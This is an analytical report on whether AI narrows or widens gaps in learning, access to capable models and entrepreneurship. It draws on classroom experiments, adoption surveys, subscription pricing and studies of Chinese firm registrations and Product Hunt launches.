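More capable AI may make the least difference when the goal is to improve a person's own ability. Chess engines could beat the best human players years before Lichess collected these data, and their feedback was free. The gap between players still widened, because a better engine doesn't make players study the games they lost.

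## Can AI teach and inspire people who lack teachers and role models?

Free online courses are the closest precedent for teaching by AI. In 2012 leading American universities began to put whole courses on the internet. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Education, the hope was that a construction worker in Atlanta or a grandmother in India could study with Harvard's professors for free. Enthusiasts had expected the same from radio in the 1930s and television in the 1960s.

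Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education*, examined who took 68 of these courses, offered by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 2012 and 2014. They matched the addresses of 164,198 American participants to census data on neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. On average, participants came from neighbourhoods where the typical household earned about $12,000 a year more than in the country as a whole. Among participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000. Teenagers with a parent who had a degree also had 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate as similar teenagers in the same course whose parents had no degree. Among adults, the differences in finishing by family background were small.

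The courses were free, so something other than price kept poorer teenagers away. They may never have heard of the courses, or never thought of a Harvard course as meant for someone like them. Hansen and Reich's data don't show how much each of these mattered. The data also don't show that the courses widened any gap in knowledge, since the richer teenagers might have learned the same things elsewhere. Free teaching can narrow gaps, too. Hansen and Reich point out that early research on *Sesame Street* found that better-off children watched more of it and learned at least as much, but a later study found that the programme had narrowed a gap in school readiness.

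Unlike a recorded lecture, a chatbot can answer a student who gets stuck, but it can also do the student's exercises for them.

### What learners keep when the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested both possibilities on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar ones. The researchers varied only the help available during practice. Some classes had textbooks and notes, others had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and a third group had a version with safeguards. The prompt for that version included the correct solutions and the mistakes teachers expected, along with instructions to give hints but not the answer.

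| Average score | No AI | Plain GPT-4 | GPT-4 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI where allowed | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half but lowered exam scores by about a sixth. The chatbot with safeguards neither lowered nor raised exam scores. Both chatbots also reduced the spread of marks during practice, as AI did in most workplace experiments, but not in the exam, so the gap in what these pupils knew remained.

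Most of the harm seems to have come from pupils letting the chatbot do the thinking, not from its mistakes, so a more accurate model wouldn't prevent it. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked the plain version of GPT-4 for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. But pupils did little worse on the exam problems that matched its errors than on the others.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a chatbot that was very unlikely to be wrong. It used the newer GPT-5, and in the two maths experiments the researchers had given it each problem and its solution. American adults recruited online worked through about a dozen fraction problems, with or without the chatbot. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.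 In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%. That gap is too large, because the researchers had dropped anyone who couldn't solve three practice problems, and AI helped weak participants pass. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand and found a smaller gap, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, AI users scored 76% and the others 89%.

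People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems in the first and third experiments, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of persistence, but the loss may be fairly shallow. The participants received a flat fee and had no reason to care about fractions. The researchers also tested them only minutes later, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a day.

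How people used the chatbot seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, although the groups had scored about equally on the opening test.

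The same split appears among professionals. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. The group with AI was not significantly faster on average and scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz about the library (0.74 SD). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned.

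Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked how the code worked | 2 | 24 | 86% |
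| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The groups are tiny, and a more curious programmer may both ask better questions and remember more. Still, learning took strikingly little extra time. The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who let the AI do everything.

### Why sensible people take the shortcut

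*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models how this could play out over years. Skill, effort and AI help add up to the total input to a piece of work, and people add effort until more isn't worth the trouble. Suppose everyone stops once the total reaches 10. Someone with a skill of 3 puts in 7 units of effort without AI, and 3 with AI help worth 4. Their work is just as good, but they get less than half the practice. With the same help, someone with a skill of 7 goes from 3 units of effort to none, and their total rises to 11.

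If effort builds skill, both people now learn less than they would have. Aouad and colleagues show that in the long run the lost skill can outweigh the AI's help, so people with better AI end up doing worse work. They then assume, more realistically, that the AI sometimes fails and that people differ in how well they spot this. The population can then split in two, with those who started ahead putting in more effort and widening their lead.

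The model assumes that people ignore how taking a shortcut now affects their skill later. That is often true of teenagers, and a large part of a teacher's job is to care about their future skill on their behalf. A learner without a teacher has to do this alone. The Turkish pupils show how hard that is. Those with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the safeguarded version wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

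### Where AI has improved learning

Other experiments have found gains, including one with an ordinary chatbot and no safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tool and others none. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 63% and the others 56%, a difference of 0.27 SD. A week later, the AI group was still 5 points ahead.

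Students in the AI group broke the test's rules more often, and Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to a third of the immediate gain. But the result after a week is hard to dismiss, and it is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

The most likely reason is what people asked AI for. At Middlebury, students most often used AI to explain concepts, and those with AI spent as long on the task as the others but did less drafting and more reading. Their reward also depended on their results. In the fractions experiments, most people wanted the answer and had nothing to gain from learning. Contractor and Reyes do not predict that AI will raise learning in general, since students with real coursework and other things to do may just finish early.

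They also compared their results with those of 13 other randomised experiments. The average gain in unassisted performance was 0.18 SD, with losses mostly where AI could do the practice for the learner and gains mostly where it acted as a coach. Two of the coaching trials took place in poor countries. In Nigeria, the World Bank tested after-school English classes in which pupils used Microsoft's Copilot with a teacher's guidance, and a trial in Sierra Leone tested classroom practice with a chatbot. Test scores rose by between 0.21 and 0.26 SD, a large gain for an education programme. But teachers ran the sessions in both places, and the Nigerian classes gave pupils extra schooling as well as access to AI. These trials are better evidence for giving chatbots to teachers in poor schools than for giving pupils chatbots in place of teachers.

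In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to build the coaching into the software. Their study followed 770 pupils at ten Taipei high schools through a five-month programming course. All the pupils had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a real effort, and they had to solve each problem before moving to the next. For a randomly chosen half, software set the difficulty of each new problem based on the pupil's conversations with the chatbot and successive attempts at the code. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

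The pupils with personal sequences did 0.15 SD better on a written exam with no devices. They had spent longer on the problems, made more attempts and asked the chatbot better questions, though they hadn't solved more problems. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial shows only that steering pupils works better than having a chatbot just answer their questions.

### Who gains?

Few of these studies report results by background. Those that do disagree.

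| Study and comparison | Weaker or disadvantaged group | Stronger or better-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes: lowest quarter by college grades, against the other three | 0.05 SD | 0.19 to 0.29 SD |
| Chung and colleagues: beginners, against pupils who could already program | 0.22 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Chung and colleagues: less selective schools, against more selective ones | 0.17 SD | 0.04 SD |
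| English science trials: pupils eligible for extra funding, against the rest | 0.28 SD | 0.35 SD |

The last row comes from *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which reports small randomised trials of the tutoring platform Medly with pupils preparing for GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16. It is the only row that compares pupils by family circumstances, based on whether their school receives the Pupil Premium for them, which is extra funding for disadvantaged pupils. Medly seems to have helped pupils with and without this funding about equally.

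Any of the four differences could be due to chance, because the subgroups in each study are small. If there is a pattern, it is that strong students gained more when they could use a chatbot as they liked, while beginners did at least as well when the software guided them. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to favour abler people under a tight deadline, because asking good questions and checking the answers takes time, and to let weaker people catch up when the deadline is removed. The results fit this prediction too, since the Middlebury students had 35 minutes and the Taipei pupils had five months.

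The Taipei result is not evidence about the most disadvantaged pupils. The education journalist Jill Barshay notes that the pupils had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen their college applications, and that many had highly educated parents. Hansen and Reich found the same selection in online courses.

### A patient tutor or a shortcut?

The hopeful view is that anyone with a phone now has a tutor that will answer any number of questions. The best argument for it is that the experiments compare AI with teaching that some people don't have. The Turkish pupils who did better than the plain chatbot's users had just heard a teacher explain the topic, and they practised with a textbook in a supervised classroom. For someone who has left school, or whose school has no physics teacher, a chatbot that is worse than a good lesson could still be much better than nothing. However,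 none of these school trials tested a chatbot on young people who had no teacher.

It is plausible but unproven that chatbots do the most harm to disadvantaged learners, who may have no teacher to stop them using AI as a shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable, but their experiments didn't test this. Bastani and colleagues looked for differences between kinds of pupil and found little. There is stronger evidence that shortcuts are common. FutureEd, an American education think tank, describes a June 2026 working paper called *Faster Completion, Less Learning* as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work.

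Much depends on who sets up the tool. The two Turkish chatbots ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions, which teachers had helped to write. A well-run school can supply such instructions and a room where pupils can't open other websites. A teenager alone with a general chatbot can also ask for hints, but has to want them. That is probably a smaller obstacle for the people this question is most about, because someone who badly wants to learn electronics and has no teacher has little reason to cheat. AI is likely to help that person learn, and the loss from shortcuts will fall mostly on people studying what they were told to study.

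AI could also change how teachers work, sometimes for the worse. According to FutureEd, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* is based on a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in a chain of Turkish private schools. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the maths study, thinks teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with little thought of their own. Pupils with educated parents can more easily make up for a poor worksheet at home. Ken Koedinger, a pioneer of tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, told Barshay about experiments with a different approach, in which AI alerts remote human tutors when a struggling student is losing focus.

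### Can a chatbot be a role model?

A person who wants to learn electronics is already past the first step, which is becoming interested. Exposure is about how that interest arises, and people seem to matter more for that than information does.

The best guide is an American finding that girls were more likely to become inventors if they grew up near more women inventors, but not if they grew up near more male inventors. A man who designs heart valves knows as much about them as a woman who does, so if children mainly picked up information, either neighbour would do. Girls must have been getting something else from the women, perhaps encouragement, introductions, or just the sight of someone like themselves doing the job.

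A chatbot can supply some of this. It can encourage a girl, tell her which competition to enter and comment on her project, but it can't be a woman who grew up on her street and now holds patents, or phone a colleague about a summer job. A more basic limitation is that it mostly responds to questions. A child who has never heard of biomedical engineering won't ask a chatbot about it, but could hear about it from an inventor who comes to dinner and talks about work.

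Gaddam (2026), a high school student writing for an economics website at the University of Chicago, argues that technical information has already spread widely while mentoring, money and networks have not. About 35% of American high schools taught basic computer science in 2018, and the latest figure for public high schools is 57.5%. The number of students taking one national computing exam more than doubled between 2018 and 2024. Patenting remains very unequal, but that proves little so far because a 15-year-old who first encountered programming in 2018 is now 23, and few people hold patents at that age.

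The AI experiments provide little evidence about exposure because they measure students' learning rather than their aspirations. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* comes closer by studying AI-supported mentoring among socioeconomically disadvantaged students. The system could discuss study strategies but not give answers, and the paper reports that it can help students manage their own learning. This is useful mentoring, but it is different from leading a student to consider becoming a scientist.

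An experiment could test whether an AI mentor can inspire children as much as a human one. Researchers would recruit 13-year-olds in places with few inventors and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would carry on as usual. The second would have an AI mentor for a year that raised subjects unprompted, showed them what people in a field do all day and suggested small projects. The third would have monthly video calls with a working engineer or scientist, covering the same material, and the fourth would have both. If the second group changed as much as the third, information and encouragement would be enough. If only the third and fourth changed, contact with a person would matter.

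Randomizing two more things would make the results much more informative. The first is the field each child hears about, such as medical devices or software. If the mentoring works as growing up among inventors did, children should lean towards their assigned field, whereas a child who merely became keener on school might choose either. The second is whether the human mentor is a man or a woman, and whether the AI introduces girls to the careers of real women.

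The first outcome to measure would be which subjects the children chose two or three years later. If 10% of the comparison group chose an engineering subject, the study would need about 1,800 children in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 13%, and more if it assigned whole classes together. Detecting a rise in the patenting rate from Finland's 0.67% to 1% would take about 12,000 children in each group and a wait of twenty years or more.

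## Who uses AI, and who gets the most capable models?

A chatbot can only teach or encourage people who use one. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% used AI chatbots and about a quarter used one every day (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Many people who use AI at work do so only occasionally. In August 2026, 53% of American employees used it in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, as Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share using AI daily grew by 60% in a year, while the share using it at all grew by 18%. The total includes people who use AI only a few times a year, but a person who writes software or starts a company with AI probably uses it most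 days.

The gaps between groups also depend on the kind of use a survey measures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) covers 11 tasks people might do with AI at work. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) uses an Ipsos poll of 1,533 people in the American workforce. Groundwork campaigns on economic inequality, but Ipsos' own summary, *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), describes the same divide. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) has the most recent estimates for countries.

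| Measure, all from 2026 | Group behind | Group ahead | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever uses a chatbot | Women, 47% | Men, 50% | 3 | 1.1 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Uses a chatbot daily | Women, 20% | Men, 27% | 7 | 1.4 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Ever uses a chatbot | Lower income, 41% | Upper income, 66% | 25 | 1.6 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Ever uses a chatbot | Aged 65 and over, 23% | Aged 18 to 29, 66% | 43 | 2.9 | Gottfried and colleagues |
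| Uses AI at work at least monthly | Blue-collar, 21% | White-collar, 54% | 33 | 2.6 | Groundwork Collaborative |
| Uses AI at work to interpret, translate or summarise | High school or less, 16% | Bachelor's degree or more, 46% | 30 | 2.9 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Uses generative AI, ages 15 to 64 | Developing countries, 15.4% | Rich countries, 27.5% | 12.1 | 1.8 | Microsoft |

### Which gaps are closing?

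In the United States, the gender gap in whether people use chatbots at all has closed. Men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use them in 2024, but the gap is now three points, which Pew does not count as a difference. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in OpenAI's own records, where the share of users with typically female first names rose from 37% in January 2024 to just over half by the middle of 2025.

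Men still use AI more often than women. Among people who use it at work, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the previous week, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Men also use a wider range of products. Equal shares of men and women use ChatGPT, but 22% of men and 13% of women use Microsoft's Copilot, which many people get through an employer.

People in their thirties and forties have almost caught up with those under 30 in chatbot use. Black Americans are far behind in patenting, but 49% of Black adults use chatbots, compared with 46% of white adults and 70% of Asian adults. If using AI were enough to make people inventors, Black Americans would soon close much of the patenting gap, but the gap has causes that chatbots may not address.

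NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025) reported that women were catching up and use was spreading across education levels, but income still predicted who used AI. Census figures that Bailey (2026) cites in *Who Benefits From AI? New Studies Offer an Answer* show that 77% of adults in households earning at least $150,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 42% of those in households earning under $25,000. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* dates the survey to June 2025, although Bailey calls the data new. The Pew survey, eight months later, found a smaller ratio between income groups, but it used different income brackets and a different question, so this isn't evidence that the gap narrowed.

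The gap in AI use between rich and developing countries is widening. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in rich countries and 14.1% in developing ones used generative AI, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). By the first quarter of 2026, the absolute gap had grown from 10.6 points to 12.1, and the ratio had risen from 1.75 to 1.79. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest in the spring of 2025, but from a very low base. Microsoft's figures are a better guide to the present because they are more recent and cover more tools.

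These estimates are still rough. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for which devices people own, which is hardest where most people go online by phone. Its figure for the United States is 31.3%, well below Pew's 49%, so the trend is more reliable than the level. Individual countries also differ widely from the averages. The United Arab Emirates ranks first at 70.1%, and the United States ranks 21st. South Africa reached 23.1%, IT-Online reports, well above the average for developing countries.

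Microsoft researchers cited by Malay Mail (2026) attribute much of the divide to unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills. Language matters too, because AI models have historically worked best in English. Use rose fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan after models improved in Asian languages. Better models can remove the language barrier, but they can't make up for a lack of reliable electricity.

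### Jobs, income and starting to use AI

Part of the gap in AI use at work comes from the jobs themselves, since a chatbot can do fewer of a roofer's tasks than an accountant's. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services used AI every day in August 2026. The share was 17% or lower in every other industry.

Differences between groups are smaller among people who already use AI. Among workers who use it in their jobs, 75% of those with a bachelor's degree had used it in the previous week, compared with 59% of those with a high school education or less, a ratio of 1.3. Among all workers, the ratio for using AI to interpret or summarise text is 2.9. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, an analysis of Census data on 7,209 adults, found that richer people were more likely to use AI. Among users, however, income was only weakly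 related to how many things they used it for, and education and age mattered more.

People who use AI tend to have better jobs. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) surveyed more than 17,000 workers and counted a job as a "quality job" if it offered things like fair pay, a predictable schedule and room to grow. Of those who used AI at least weekly, 52% had such a job, compared with 32% of those who never used it. Good employers may be quicker to buy AI, so this doesn't show that AI improves jobs. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports that 54% of the employees in the Gallup study hadn't used AI at work.

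The most striking figures come from a Financial Times and Focaldata poll, cited by Bailey, in which over 60% of high earners in the United States and Britain used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. The figure for high earners is probably too high, since Gallup found that even in the technology industry only 44% of workers used AI daily at work.

Use outside work may matter more for latent talent. A warehouse worker with an idea for an app doesn't need a manager's permission to try it in the evening. Among employed Americans who had used AI in the past week, half used it mainly for personal purposes, according to Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*. In a 2025 survey described in the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality*, 55% of people who used generative AI for work agreed that it let them take on new tasks. Bailey reports that in a survey of 81,000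 users of Anthropic's Claude, low-wage workers said they had made large productivity gains, often because they could do things they couldn't do before. But these workers had already found Claude and answered a survey about it, so they are unlikely to resemble other low-wage workers.

### Why people in the same job differ

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, journalism and software development, where a chatbot could help with many tasks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and employment. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. A gap remained between men and women in the same occupation and workplace, so the type of job can't fully explain it. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users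 before ChatGPT existed, despite having less experience.

Workers who saw a use for ChatGPT often said that their employer restricted it or that they needed training first. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a later survey in which 83% of workers used chatbots where the employer encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. The gaps between demographic groups were also smaller where employers encouraged use. Gallup found a similar pattern in American organisations that have adopted AI. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, but only 36% strongly agree. Encouragement may not cause all of the difference, because managers probably push AI hardest where it is most useful.

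Women may also use AI less because they are less confident with it, though using it less could itself lower their confidence. In the Pew survey, 22% of men and 15% of women were very or extremely confident with chatbots. JFF (2026), an American nonprofit that works on jobs and training, found that 31% of women and 44% of men wanted to become more familiar with AI tools. Nearly half the women thought AI was doing more harm than good, so some of the gap reflects a considered judgement about AI.

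Few people seem to avoid AI entirely because they fear what others will think. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, fewer than one in five told Pew that fear of judgement was a reason, while six in ten said lack of interest was a major one. But those answers don't cover people who use AI rarely or hide their use, and their caution may be sensible. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which engineers rated identical code. They rated the programmer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the programmer had used AI, and the penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men.

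Humlum and Vestergaard tested one remedy in a randomised experiment. They told some Danish workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on the tasks in their own job. The workers changed their beliefs and said they intended to use it more, but hardly any more of them did. Training looks more promising, though the evidence for it is weaker. Google research in Britain, which Bailey cites, found that daily use among women tripled after a single training session. But use was rising quickly everywhere and the study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Training might still work better than information alone because a session gives people an hour of practice on their own work.

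Neither remedy reaches the largest group. About seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year. Many have no need for one, but others may be uninterested because they have never seen anyone like them build something with AI, much as a lack of exposure keeps children from becoming inventors.

### What a subscription buys

People who use AI get different models and usage limits depending on what they pay. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send it ten messages every five hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, and they got one message a day to the slower version that reasons at length. The $20-a-month plan allowed 160 messages every three hours and 3,000 a week to the reasoning version. For $200 a month, subscribers got practically unlimited use and a stronger version, GPT-5 Pro. Anthropic and Google also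 charged about $20 a month for an ordinary plan in 2025, and $200 and $250 respectively for their top plans. The companies often change the limits, but limits like these affect what people can do with AI, since ten messages are plenty for a tax question but very few for building a program.

The table compares the 2025 prices with the incomes in the Census survey and the incomes of the Kenyan business owners who received an AI adviser.

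| Monthly income | $20 plan, share of income | $200 plan, share of income |
|---|---|---|
| American household on $150,000 a year ($12,500) | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| American household on $25,000 a year ($2,083) | 1% | 10% |
| Kenyan owner near the top of the range ($340) | 6% | 59% |
| Kenyan owner near the bottom ($15) | 133% | 1,333% |

A tool that pays for itself can be worth buying even on a small income, but people who earn less must free more hours of paid work to recover its price. An American who earns $40 an hour recovers the price of a $200 monthly plan if it frees five hours of paid work a month. A Kenyan business owner who makes $340 from 200 hours of work earns $1.70 an hour and would need to free about 118 hours. On a $20 plan, the American needs to free half an hour and the Kenyan about twelve hours. Companies can charge less in poorer countries. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a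 plan in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50.

Agents cost more than chat because they use computing power for as long as they work. Bailey quotes a prediction by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company's 75,000 employees could one day work alongside 7.5 million agents, or 100 each. If an agent cost $2 an hour to run, an invented figure, and worked 160 hours a month, each employee's agents would cost $32,000 a month, which few individuals could afford. But someone starting a company may need only one agent for a 40-hour week, which would cost $80, while a programmer on $60 an hour would charge $2,400. Cheap agents could therefore let many more people build things and still leave them far behind firms that can run thousands.

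### Models that money can't buy

Some models aren't sold to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies and others that maintain important software. The restriction is reasonable because attackers could use the same ability, but it means a gifted amateur without an institutional affiliation has less powerful tools than a security team at a large firm. When a company vets its users, people need credentials to get the tool as well as to get noticed afterwards.

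AI laboratories also use stronger models than they release, and sometimes share them with chosen partners. For example, the startup that proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 used a non-public Anthropic model, according to The Quantum Insider. Outsiders can't tell how far ahead such models are. People who get early access have a head start because of their position or contacts.

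Unequal access to the most capable models stems from the concentration of computing power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on about 500 large AI computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the total performance and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of that performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, as governments and universities fell behind. The data cover only a fraction of the world's machines, but the broad picture is widely accepted. A scientist in Nairobi can rent time on an American cluster, but at a price set for American budgets, and can't decide which languages or problems the next large model will handle well.

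### How far open-weight models level things

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do the most to widen access to capable AI. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to the calculation in Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag was longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker can't raise the price, ask for an employer's name or block their country.

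Open-weight models can also be cheap. Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in the company's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but cost a tenth as much, The Rundown AI reported in December. If an attempt cost $10 with Claude and $1 with Ergo, each solved task would cost about $11.80 with Claude and $1.50 with Ergo. But Ergo is much less of a bargain for a beginner who can't tell which third of its answers are wrong.

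Downloading a model is easier than running it. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at one byte each, they take up a terabyte of memory, while a good laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes. Most people would have to rent the model from a company that runs it. Competition between such companies keeps prices down, but users still need a good internet connection and a way to pay. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop without a connection, but they are weaker.

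A three-month lag matters more for some uses than others. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model three months behind handles tasks a little over half as long as the leading model does. This hardly matters for learning electronics, writing a first app or running a small shop, because the lagging model is still better than any model available a year ago at any price. In a race to prove a theorem or launch a product, someone with the older model may lose to someone with the newer one.

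## Is AI bringing new people into business, science and mathematics?

The experiments gave people tasks, so they can't show whether AI leads anyone to start something of their own. To study that, researchers can use records of new companies, product launches and scientific papers. But the people in these records weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so researchers need another way to separate its effect from everything else that has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

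### New companies in China

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, counted the 12.8 million companies that registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres each and identified the 6% where someone had filed at least one AI patent between 2010 and 2019. They assumed that people in those places would be quickest to use chatbots. Within each city, they compared how registrations changed after ChatGPT's release in hexagons with and without AI patents.

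The hexagons with AI patents gained about five more new firms a quarter than the others. Nationally, that is 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6% of all registrations. The whole increase came from small firms, with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000), while registrations of larger firms fell. New firms in these places also had fewer shareholders and smaller founding teams, and a smaller share of their founders had started another company in the previous three years. Growth was strongest in fields such as retail, business services and online platforms, where a chatbot can do much of the work.

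Cai and colleagues conclude that AI replaces some of the experience, money and staff that a new business used to need. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in mainland China, so founders had to access it through foreign accounts and proxy connections or use the Chinese chatbots that began to appear in early 2023.

Comparing neighbourhoods within a city removes anything that affected the whole city equally, such as a local subsidy, but busy neighbourhoods could still gain more firms for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a business district with AI patents normally gets 50 new firms a quarter and a quiet suburb gets two. If registrations rose by 10% everywhere, the district would gain five more firms a quarter and the suburb 0.2, and the difference would look like an effect of AI. Registrations did rise nationally, by about 15% between the two halves of the period. Cai and colleagues have a good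 answer to this objection. When they used other patents in place of AI patents, the effect largely disappeared, even though places with many patents of any kind tend to be busy.

Two other events are harder to rule out as explanations. China abandoned its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and some districts may have recovered faster than their neighbours. Then a revised company law, adopted in December 2023, required shareholders to pay in the capital they declare within five years, which gave founders a strong reason to declare less. A founder who would have declared 2 million yuan in 2022 might have declared 500,000 in 2024, and the firm would then count as small. Small firms rose from 34% to 51% of new registrations, and their number grew by 1.5 million. Cai and colleagues attribute roughly 400,000 firms over two years to AI, so AI probably explains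 only a minority of that increase. I trust the findings on total entry and first-time founders more than the one on firm size.

Even if taken at face value, the result is mixed evidence that AI unlocks latent talent. More people started a first company, but the additional founders were in neighbourhoods that already had AI expertise, so the absolute gap in first-time founding between those neighbourhoods and the rest of the same city grew.

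### Products launched alone

Many people try out an idea long before they start a company. Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, studied launches on Product Hunt, an American website where people launch apps and other digital products and visitors vote on them. Launches rose by 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023, and had nearly doubled by 2025. By then, launches by people working alone had grown almost 90% more than launches by teams. The share of solo founders rose most in categories that teams had dominated, such as business software and financial technology. That fits the idea that AI can replace a partner who codes or designs.

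Teams could use ChatGPT too, so this comparison measures a shift from teams towards individuals and gives little evidence of how many launches AI caused in total. It would also be misleading if something else affected the two groups differently. Large technology companies began laying off tens of thousands of people at about the same time, and a programmer who has just lost a job has the skill and time to launch an app alone. Teams' share of all launches also fell by only two percentage points between the periods before and after ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with solo launches growing so much faster than team launches, unless most of the solo growth came late.

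Most of these products were one-offs, as they always had been on the site. The share of solo launches updated within a year fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3% afterwards. Since the number of solo launches was growing so quickly, the number that were updated may have stayed about the same.

AI widened participation here, but solo founders' share of the site's daily top ten fell from 50% before ChatGPT to 47% afterwards, even though far more of them were competing. Teams of five or more gained the most.

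Kim and colleagues think that the best products still depend on several people's experience and judgement, which a chatbot can't fully replace. Another possible explanation is that the ranking reflects votes and comments, and five founders have more friends and former colleagues to provide them than one. Product Hunt tries to discount votes that aren't genuine, but votes from friends would still count as genuine. If contacts explain the result, solo founders are held back by a lack of recognition, which a better product won't fix.

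Neither study covers founders' schooling or their parents' incomes. A first-time founder in Shenzhen may be an engineer leaving a large firm, and working alone isn't a disadvantage in itself. Patent records would be more useful because economists have already linked them to family income. But patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so most applications filed since mid-2025 are still unpublished, and tracing the inventors' families takes years.

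### Do scientists publish more with AI?

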